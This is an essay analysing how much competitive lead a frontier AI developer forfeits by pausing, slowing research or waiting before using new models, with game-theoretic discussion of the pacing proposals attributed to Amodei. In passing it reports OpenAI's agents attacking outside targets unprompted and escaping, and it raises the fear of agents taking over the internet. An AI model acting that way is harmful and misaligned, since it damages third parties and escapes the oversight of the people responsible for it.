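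The leader can lose as much ground in a long, mild slowdown as in a short stop. It would lose about 1.6 points from six weeks at a standstill, twelve weeks at half speed or a year at 88% of full speed.

A leader could slow to about half speed by moving chips out of research. If Larsen and Dean's example company cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to their proposed cap of 15%, its researchers would have 23% of their former compute. Parrack's estimate implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so research would continue at about 48% of full speed. An independent follower would catch up after 13 months.

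### If followers learn from the leader

Real followers also learn from the leader's outputs, published methods and former employees. The further behind they are, the more there is to learn. The model can represent this by setting the follower's pace at a + bG. Here a is what the follower gains each year from its own research, and b is what it gains from copying for each point it is behind. The gap then changes at a rate of

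dG/dt = sg − a − bG

In the model, the gap stays at 8 points while the leader runs at full speed, because measured lags have been fairly steady for years. The follower must then also gain 14 points a year, so a + 8b = 14. If half of the follower's pace is its own, a is 7 and b is 0.875. If none of it is, a is 0 and b is 1.75.

When the leader stops, s is 0 and the gap after t years is

G = (8 + a/b) × e^(−bt) − a/b

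For the half-dependent follower, the gap becomes 16e^(−0.875t) − 8, which reaches zero after ln 2 / 0.875 = 0.79 years, or 9.5 months. For the fully dependent follower, it becomes 8e^(−1.75t), which halves every 4.8 months but never reaches zero, because a follower that only copies learns less as it gets closer.

| Length of a complete stop | Gap with an independent follower | Gap with a half-dependent follower | Gap with a fully dependent follower |
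|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Three months | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Six months | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| One year | −6.0 | −1.5 | 1.4 |
| Time until the gap closes | 6.9 months | 9.5 months | Never |

Negative numbers mean the follower is ahead. Once the half-dependent follower passes the leader, it has nothing left to copy and continues at 7 points a year.

The six-week figures are almost identical because followers can't use up much of the leader's existing work in that time. After six months, the gap with a fully dependent follower is more than three times the gap with an independent one.

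Nobody has measured how dependent real followers are on the leader. According to *America First*, an essay from August 2026, only one country in the world can produce a frontier model. If so, Chinese developers might be almost fully dependent. But the evidence on distillation suggests they do much of the work themselves, which would make them only partly dependent.

The model also assumes that followers learn from everything the leader has done. If they learned only from its newest releases, their pace would drop as soon as the leader stopped. A half-dependent follower would gain only 7 points a year from the first day, and the leader would lose 0.8 points in a six-week stop instead of 1.5. MiniMax's rush to Anthropic's newest model suggests that new releases matter. But a developer several months behind can still learn a lot from older ones, so 1.5 points seems more likely.

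Dependence matters even more if the leader slows down for good. At half speed, the leader's gap over a fully dependent follower halves, settling at 4 points. The lag ends up the same as before, because the leader now takes 6.9 months to gain 4 points, as long as it used to take to gain 8. The leader can keep a lead indefinitely only if it moves faster than its followers could on their own. A half-dependent follower can make 7 points a year without help, as fast as the slowed leader, so the gap gradually shrinks towards zero.

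### What happens after the pause

An independent follower keeps whatever it gained during the slowdown. If a six-month stop cuts the gap to 1 point and both developers then gain 14 points a year, the gap stays at 1 point.

A dependent follower falls behind again after the pause. It has less left to copy, so it moves more slowly than the leader until the gap returns to its old size, even if the leader goes no faster than before. The lost part of the lead halves every 9.5 months for a half-dependent follower and every 4.8 months for a fully dependent one. A year after a six-month stop ends, the gap is back to 5.6 points in the half-dependent case and 7.2 in the fully dependent case. The leader recovers sooner if its larger supply of chips also makes its research faster than the follower's.

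The leader might also catch up with where it would have been without the slowdown. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, warns that delaying training produces an "algorithmic overhang", in which researchers keep finding better methods during the delay and the next training run can use them all at once. If a leader recovers half of the 7 points it would have gained in six months, its lead over an independent follower rises from 1 point to 4.5.

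This kind of rebound requires research to continue during the pause, so a leader that stops everything should expect a smaller one. The leader recovers some of its lead by progressing faster than usual after the pause, but that faster progress loses some of the extra time the pause had added before more dangerous models arrive.

A leader could also use the pause to make itself harder to copy. If better security reduced b by a fifth for a half-dependent follower, the gap would eventually settle at 7/0.7 = 10 points instead of 8. The extra 2 points are more than the leader would lose by stopping for six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post speculates that something similar has already begun, with Chinese companies falling behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder, but the scores of recent Chinese models don't clearly support this.

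### How sensitive the results are

The starting gap is uncertain. The gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 is 7.75 points in Epoch AI's May data and 10.7 points in its September data. An independent follower would need 6.6 months to close the smaller gap and 9.2 months to close the larger one. That difference in catch-up time is as large as the difference between an independent follower and a half-dependent one.

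Followers also progress at different rates. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 ECI points a year and Moonshot 13.8. An independent follower would close an 8-point gap with a stopped leader in 5.9 months at Z.ai's rate or 7.0 months at Moonshot's. scaling01 also estimated that Anthropic was gaining 18.1 points a year excluding Mythos Preview and 25 including it. If Anthropic led Moonshot, stopped for six weeks and then resumed at 18.1 points a year, it would take a little over four months to regain the 1.6 points of lead it had lost. Its score would still be about 2 points lower than if it had never stopped.

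Even a short slowdown can forfeit the lead over a rival that is only weeks behind. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, its best ECI score was 157.7, compared with 156.6 for Google and 155.3 for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's May data. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, OpenAI was four weeks ahead of Google and nine weeks ahead of Anthropic. If OpenAI had stopped for six weeks, Google would have passed it but Anthropic would not have. The real order was uncertain, since Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.4 Pro alone runs from 155.1 to 165.4. These companies have so little to copy from each other that they are best treated as independent followers, so a slowdown by the leader would hardly slow its rivals.

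If progress is speeding up, a long pause forfeits more of the lead, but a short one forfeits about the same amount. Suppose an independent follower starts at 14 points a year and doubles its pace every six months. It would close the 8-point gap in five months, compared with 6.9 at a constant pace. After a six-month stop it would be 2 points ahead instead of 1 point behind. In a six-week stop, the leader would lose 1.7 points, barely more than at a constant pace. This assumes that the follower can keep accelerating while the leader stands still, which is doubtful if the acceleration comes mostly from the leader's models.

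An unreleased model extends the leader's lead. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview was about 4.4 points above the best public model when Anthropic's staff first had it. Adding those 4.4 points to a public gap of 8 would leave an independent follower with 10.6 months of catching up to do, or less if the follower also had a better unreleased model.

A leader can also hide a pause by releasing a model it has held back. If that model scored 4.4 points above its best public one, the leader could stop all progress and its public scores could still keep to the usual pace for almost four months. Conversely, scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 appeared to catch up in July 2026 partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had better models that they were holding back, in part because the legal position on releasing them was unclear.

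### What a six-week delay might cost

At the frontier's long-run pace, a complete six-week stop would forfeit 1.6 ECI points. That is close to the most Anthropic's delay could forfeit, because Anthropic can still raise its ECI score through reinforcement learning on its existing models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to write code and solve science problems, which are skills the index measures.

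If other research made up for half of the delay, Anthropic would lose 0.8 points. Lifland's median estimate of two to three days corresponds to a loss of only 0.1 points, though Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive, not ECI scores. Amodei expects smaller projects to make up for far less of the delay than Lifland expects, which would put the loss nearer to 1.6 points.

These figures don't include the effect of Anthropic moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. If their absence slowed research by 5% for a year, Anthropic would lose another 0.7 points. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows that moving people for a long time could reduce Anthropic's lead about as much as postponing a run.

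The loss won't be spread evenly over time, because a developer's score jumps with each new model. Suppose a leader normally releases a model every 130 days, each 5 points better than the last, and a delay makes every later release six weeks (42 days) late. For 42 days out of every 130, the leader is 5 points below where it would have been, and the rest of the time it loses nothing. The average loss is 1.6 points, as before, but a rival can take first place by releasing a good enough model during those 42 days.

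Full speed may also be an unrealistic baseline. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace could avoid setbacks like OpenAI's forced pauses and cancelled release. If six weeks of planned safety work prevented 25 days of interruption, the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses, the net delay would be 17 days, or about 0.7 points. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's extra precautions would prevent such an interruption.

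### What a wait before using each new model might cost

The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would reduce the lead much less than a stop of the same length, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier. As a rough calculation, if newer models caused all of that acceleration, researchers using models 60 days older than the newest would work at 2^(−60/365), or 89%, of full speed. The table shows how much progress a leader would lose in a year at that speed.

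| Waiting period | Research speed | Points lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97% | 0.4 |
| 60 days | 89% | 1.5 |
| 90 days | 84% | 2.2 |

A 60-day wait kept up for a year would therefore forfeit about as much lead as a single six-week stop. These figures are probably too high for the present, since more chips and people must have contributed to the acceleration. They would be too low for a period in which AI does most of the research and each new model is far better at it than the last. elifland and romeo similarly distinguish a cap on research compute, which slows a company immediately, from a wait of this kind, which has most of its effect in the long term.

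Forecasts that include AI-run research give longer delays. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by 37 days. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also assumes the wait applies to every small improvement, while Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities".

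Waits before successive models add up, but the total delay is shorter than the total time spent waiting. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself, and considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If research stopped completely during each wait, six 14-day waits would cause 84 days of delay and six 60-day waits would cause 360. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half as much delay in both cases.

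An independent follower would gain a day on the leader for each day of delay. If only the leader adopted the 14-day wait, 37 days of delay would reduce a lead of 6.9 months to 5.6. The 60-day wait would reduce it to 2.7 months. Either wait would put the leader behind an American rival that trailed by only a few weeks and had no such rule. If the law applied to every American company, as Amodei proposes, their order would probably change little, and the delay would reduce their shared lead over China.

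## Can a leader afford to slow down, and would rivals slow down too?

Amodei thinks the United States can safely give up some of its lead over China to allow a waiting period. His opponents doubt this or question the motives of the companies asking for such rules. The calculations so far also leave out the important possibility that rivals who see the leader slow down will slow down too.

### Why Amodei wants companies to slow down together

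In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He gave two reasons for changing course in September 2026. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

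Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. In the November essay, he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely.

He doesn't want Anthropic to slow down much by itself because of his estimates of the lead. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a company that slows down by a year won't delay the most dangerous models by a year, because someone else will build them. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate this. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic gets there first and 60% when anyone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

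Under the same assumptions, slowing down a little can be worthwhile. Suppose that slowing down would raise Anthropic's chance of success from 80% to 88%, but might let a rival with a 60% chance of success overtake it. Slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of being overtaken is below about 29%, since 0.71 × 88% + 0.29 × 60% is about 80%. If the rival became more careful too, and its chance of success rose to 70%, Anthropic could accept a 44% chance of being overtaken. How much a leader should slow down therefore depends partly on how its rivals respond.

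Amodei's answer is to bind everyone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the rules he proposes for companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
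- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A model that passed set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security could not be trained or deployed.

Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. That fits Amodei's reasoning, since Anthropic could lose first place if it alone waited 60 days, but not if everyone did. But it also means that we can infer little from the voluntary wait about how Anthropic would behave if no law came.

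Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the driver has to stop, not just slow down slightly. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the idea that Anthropic has to stay near the front to be a good influence, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this, but says it would also work from second place, and that a company racing to lead on safety still draws others into the race to superintelligence.

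### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to slowing down is that the United States would lose its edge to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made this argument against a moratorium in September, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports both remarks.

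Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, so a rule that requires someone to stay in charge of each model would be hard for American open-weight developers to meet. This conflict is real for models near the frontier, but China took the lead in open-weight models before any such rule existed. Leavy reports three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months.

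Safety measures can delay a leader much less than a pause would, though much of this argument treats the two as the same. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, puts the total cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1% to 2%, against a tenfold American advantage in compute. If costs fall fourfold a year, losing 2% of its compute delays a developer by about five days (12 × ln(1/0.98) / ln 4 = 0.17 months). Alexander adds that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, with China joining by treaty.

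The estimate may be too low for the safeguards companies now need. OpenAI expects its new monitoring to add about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. That increase doesn't apply to all of the company's compute, but if it did, the same formula would give a delay of about seven weeks. Rules like these differ from a cap on research, such as Larsen and Dean's, which is meant to slow a company down.

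The measured lags also suggest that the leader could slow down briefly without losing its lead. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that American companies could slow down for a month without endangering the lead over China, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to coordinate. In a reply, StanislavKrym pointed out that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on the ECI, a level the frontier had passed exactly six months before. If Chinese developers kept their speed, a one-month halt would cut that lead to about five months.

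The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the usual American lead. Unless Chinese developers slow down too, American companies can't delay that long and stay ahead, at least not with their current lead.

### Can compute pay for the delay?

In an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, Parrack concludes that American developers could probably slow down without giving up much, because their lasting advantage is compute and their research lead is worth only a few months. Parrack also points out that going too fast can set a developer back. OpenAI lost time to pauses and a cancelled release, and notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

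Parrack suggests that American companies could use about twice as much compute for research as China does, continue to extend their lead, and use the rest of their compute for safety and security. If a leading American developer has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, it would use 57% of its chips for research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, the American developer would still progress 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese one.

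However, it would gain little time. At 57% of its compute, the American developer would run at about 76% of its full speed, so a year's progress would take 16 months. If it cut its research compute to 29%, it would only match the Chinese developer's speed, and a year's progress would take about 22 months. The country could therefore stretch one year of progress by about ten months without losing any of its lead, close to the lower end of what Amodei hoped for. These figures depend on a rough estimate of how well AI research divides into parallel work.

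Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. The first is that China pools its compute while the United States can't. In its 2025 scenario, the AI Futures Project imagined China gathering 10% of the world's advanced compute in a single national project. It put Google's share at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. On those figures, the Chinese project would have at least as much compute as OpenAI, and the advantage of 3.5 to 1 would be gone. An American slowdown would give China more time to organise such a project, and perhaps more reason to.

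The second is that export controls fail. Amodei asks for tighter controls alongside pacing, and Mowshowitz names three bills he supports to tighten them, on chip security and related matters. Combining the two makes sense because a slower leader needs its advantage in chips for longer. But the argument that a leader can slow down without losing its lead then depends on controls that smugglers have evaded on a large scale.

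Third, the United States might lose its lead by accident. To use up its lead safely, it has to know how much is left, and the measured lag between released models differs by months depending on the test. Chinese companies publish most of their strong models, so the United States would probably notice an ordinary follower catching up, but it might not notice a secret national project in time. This is a reason to keep a margin, which favours giving research 57% of compute rather than 29%.

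### What is a few months' lead worth?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions an assumption both sides of this argument share, that leading matters a great deal. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, engineers, alliances and the ability to put AI to use also matter, and a lead of a few months in models doesn't provide them. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

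The usual answer is that AI-run research could turn a small lead into a very large one. Bauschard replies that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh everything else, nobody could assume that the United States would still control it. That seems right, and it makes the few months before that point valuable for safety work as well as for speed. A leader that used them only to go faster would give up time for safety work, which is the main benefit its lead could provide.

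Another criticism is that racing can't preserve the lead. In Lawfare, critics of the race metaphor argue that military competition in AI has no finish line and that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because they copy what the leader discovers. But followers also make progress on their own, so a leader that stopped so that they had nothing to copy would still lose ground.

### Who would gain from the rules?

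David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, has been the most prominent opponent of Amodei's plan. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He preferred product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, to government approval. He also said, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

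After the November essay, he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were using regulation to keep out smaller ones. He reasoned that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can afford but the many small firms making custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

The plan weakens this argument because its rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A firm that adapts a small model for its customers would be exempt. The argument is stronger for a start-up that wants to reach the frontier, and it would be stronger still if lawmakers extended the rules to smaller models, as some safety advocates might like. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and change.

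Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have obeyed the rules, and he wants states to be free to go further than federal law. A company using regulation to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability alone isn't enough. It punishes a company only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for the worst disasters they have in mind. Under Sacks's advice to slow down without asking for anything, the first company to slow down would lose ground to the others, which is the problem that began the debate.

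Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the plan for a different reason. Karpf accepts that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and thinks the industry shouldn't police itself. The leader would benefit from rules that slowed everyone equally and kept it in first place. That is a good reason to have someone other than Amodei write the rules, but it isn't evidence about whether the dangers are real.

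Chinese commentators make a similar charge about the United States as a whole. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, thinks American companies want to slow down because Chinese ones are catching up, and predicts that "No company will actually slow down." Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments haven't given them an overwhelming edge. These critics can cite Amodei's own essay, in which he calls for stricter chip controls and action against distillation as well as pacing. An earlier Anthropic paper on competition with China said the present task was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage".

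The chip controls in Amodei's plan let the United States slow down at less risk, but they also give China reason to see the slowdown as a way to hold China back.

### When caution spreads

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it is one depends on how much the developers fear a disaster, as an invented example shows. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two developers does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. If the AI race has this structure, a leader that slows down alone will be overtaken.

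Suppose two equally advanced developers each choose to race or to pace themselves. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, it wins 80% of the time. The chance of a disaster that harms both is 2% if both pace themselves, 10% if one races and 14% if both do. Each developer's payoff is its chance of winning minus the chance of a disaster times the harm it would do.

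| One developer's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if a disaster costs 2 | Payoff if a disaster costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pace | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Race | Pace | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Pace | Race | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Race | Race | 0.22 | −0.20 |

When the loss from a disaster is set at 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a developer a higher payoff than caution, whether its rival is cautious (0.60 versus 0.46) or racing (0.22 versus 0). Both developers would be better off if both were cautious, but only an enforceable agreement or a law can get them to that outcome.

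When the penalty for a disaster is 5, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, so two developers who distrust each other will both keep racing. But caution is now the best reply to a cautious rival, with a payoff of 0.40 compared with 0.30 for racing. If one developer can convince the other that it will be cautious, the other will be cautious too, and the first will get 0.40 instead of −0.20. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player only needs to be sure that the other will be cautious.

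In general, a rival answers caution with caution if

(extra chance of disaster from racing alone) × (cost of disaster) > (extra chance of winning from racing alone)

With these numbers, racing adds 8 percentage points to the chance of disaster and 30 to the rival's chance of winning, so the rival gains from matching the slowdown only if it thinks a disaster is at least 3.75 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader slowed down less, so that a racing rival would win only 60% of the time, 1.25 times would be enough. Small slowdowns are therefore easier for a rival to match than large ones.

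The commitment must also be believable, because a developer gains the most by promising to be careful, being believed, and then racing. Embedded evaluators could help, as could Larsen and Dean's proposed reports on compute use, in which an outside auditor confirms how much each company spends on capabilities research.

A commitment to slow down can also backfire. Suppose most of the danger came from two developers pressing each other to cut corners, so that a single racer raised the chance of disaster only from 2% to 4%. Racing alone would then be fairly safe, and even a rival that rated the harm of a disaster at 5 would take advantage of the leader's caution. The number of rivals also matters, because if three companies are weeks behind the leader and two slow down, the third can still take the lead.

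Rivals may also slow down without choosing to, because they have less to copy. *America First* calls it very plausible that coordinated pacing in the United States would also slow open models elsewhere, if AI researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what keeps those models close to the frontier is about right. This kind of slowdown requires no trust, but it affects followers months behind more than an American rival nearly level with the leader.

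### What rivals have done since September

Amodei published the first essay on September 12, 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. According to Parekh, Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. At the White House on September 29, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

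We would expect these statements of support in either game, because they are easy to make and even a company that intended to race would be glad to see its rivals promise caution. Releases are better evidence, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot all released stronger models in October and November.

Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was nevertheless wrong. OpenAI stopped some of its training in September and shelved a model, and Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run. But OpenAI acted because its agents had escaped and its model had failed tests, and Anthropic says it acted on its own initiative. The assurance game requires each company to respond to the other's caution, and it isn't clear that either did.

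On November 30, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay and called for legislation, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control. These statements suggest that the leaders of the nearest rivals think a disaster would be very bad. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay, but a few days is too soon to expect one.

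Anthropic's commitment is also weak. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments rather than permanent promises. A rival deciding whether to match them would have to consider that Anthropic might drop them in January, although the company has said it may extend the delay.

So the record since September doesn't show which of the two games applies. It is most consistent with companies that fear a disaster and would prefer everyone to slow down, but don't yet trust one another enough to slow down much on their own. VandeHei and Allen point out that the calls for regulation had produced no new laws in eleven weeks.

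### Why the companies can't simply agree

Competition law makes it hard for the leading companies to build trust in the obvious way, by signing a contract, because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

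On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even talk of matching a rival's delay.

This makes the other two routes more important. A company can commit to waiting on its own and hope that others follow, which requires no agreement but works only under the conditions above. Or a law can require every company to wait equally long. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, no company would then have a reason to break the rule, provided the penalties are large enough and inspectors can catch violations. Amodei writes that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies.

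American law can't bind Chinese developers. Lifland and colleagues would begin with domestic rules anyway and extend them abroad later. Amodei likewise says his steps need not come in strict order. He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. In September, the White House established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay. The hotline might help each side learn of accidents, but it does not limit how fast either develops AI. China's foreign ministry responded to the American debate by calling for cooperation and warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

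Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a deal that binds both sides. In the game, such a threat makes racing alone less attractive to China. But it could also confirm the suspicion of the experts quoted in Global Times that pacing is a tool of containment. If the Chinese government believes this, it has less reason to expect the United States to remain cautious once China has slowed down.
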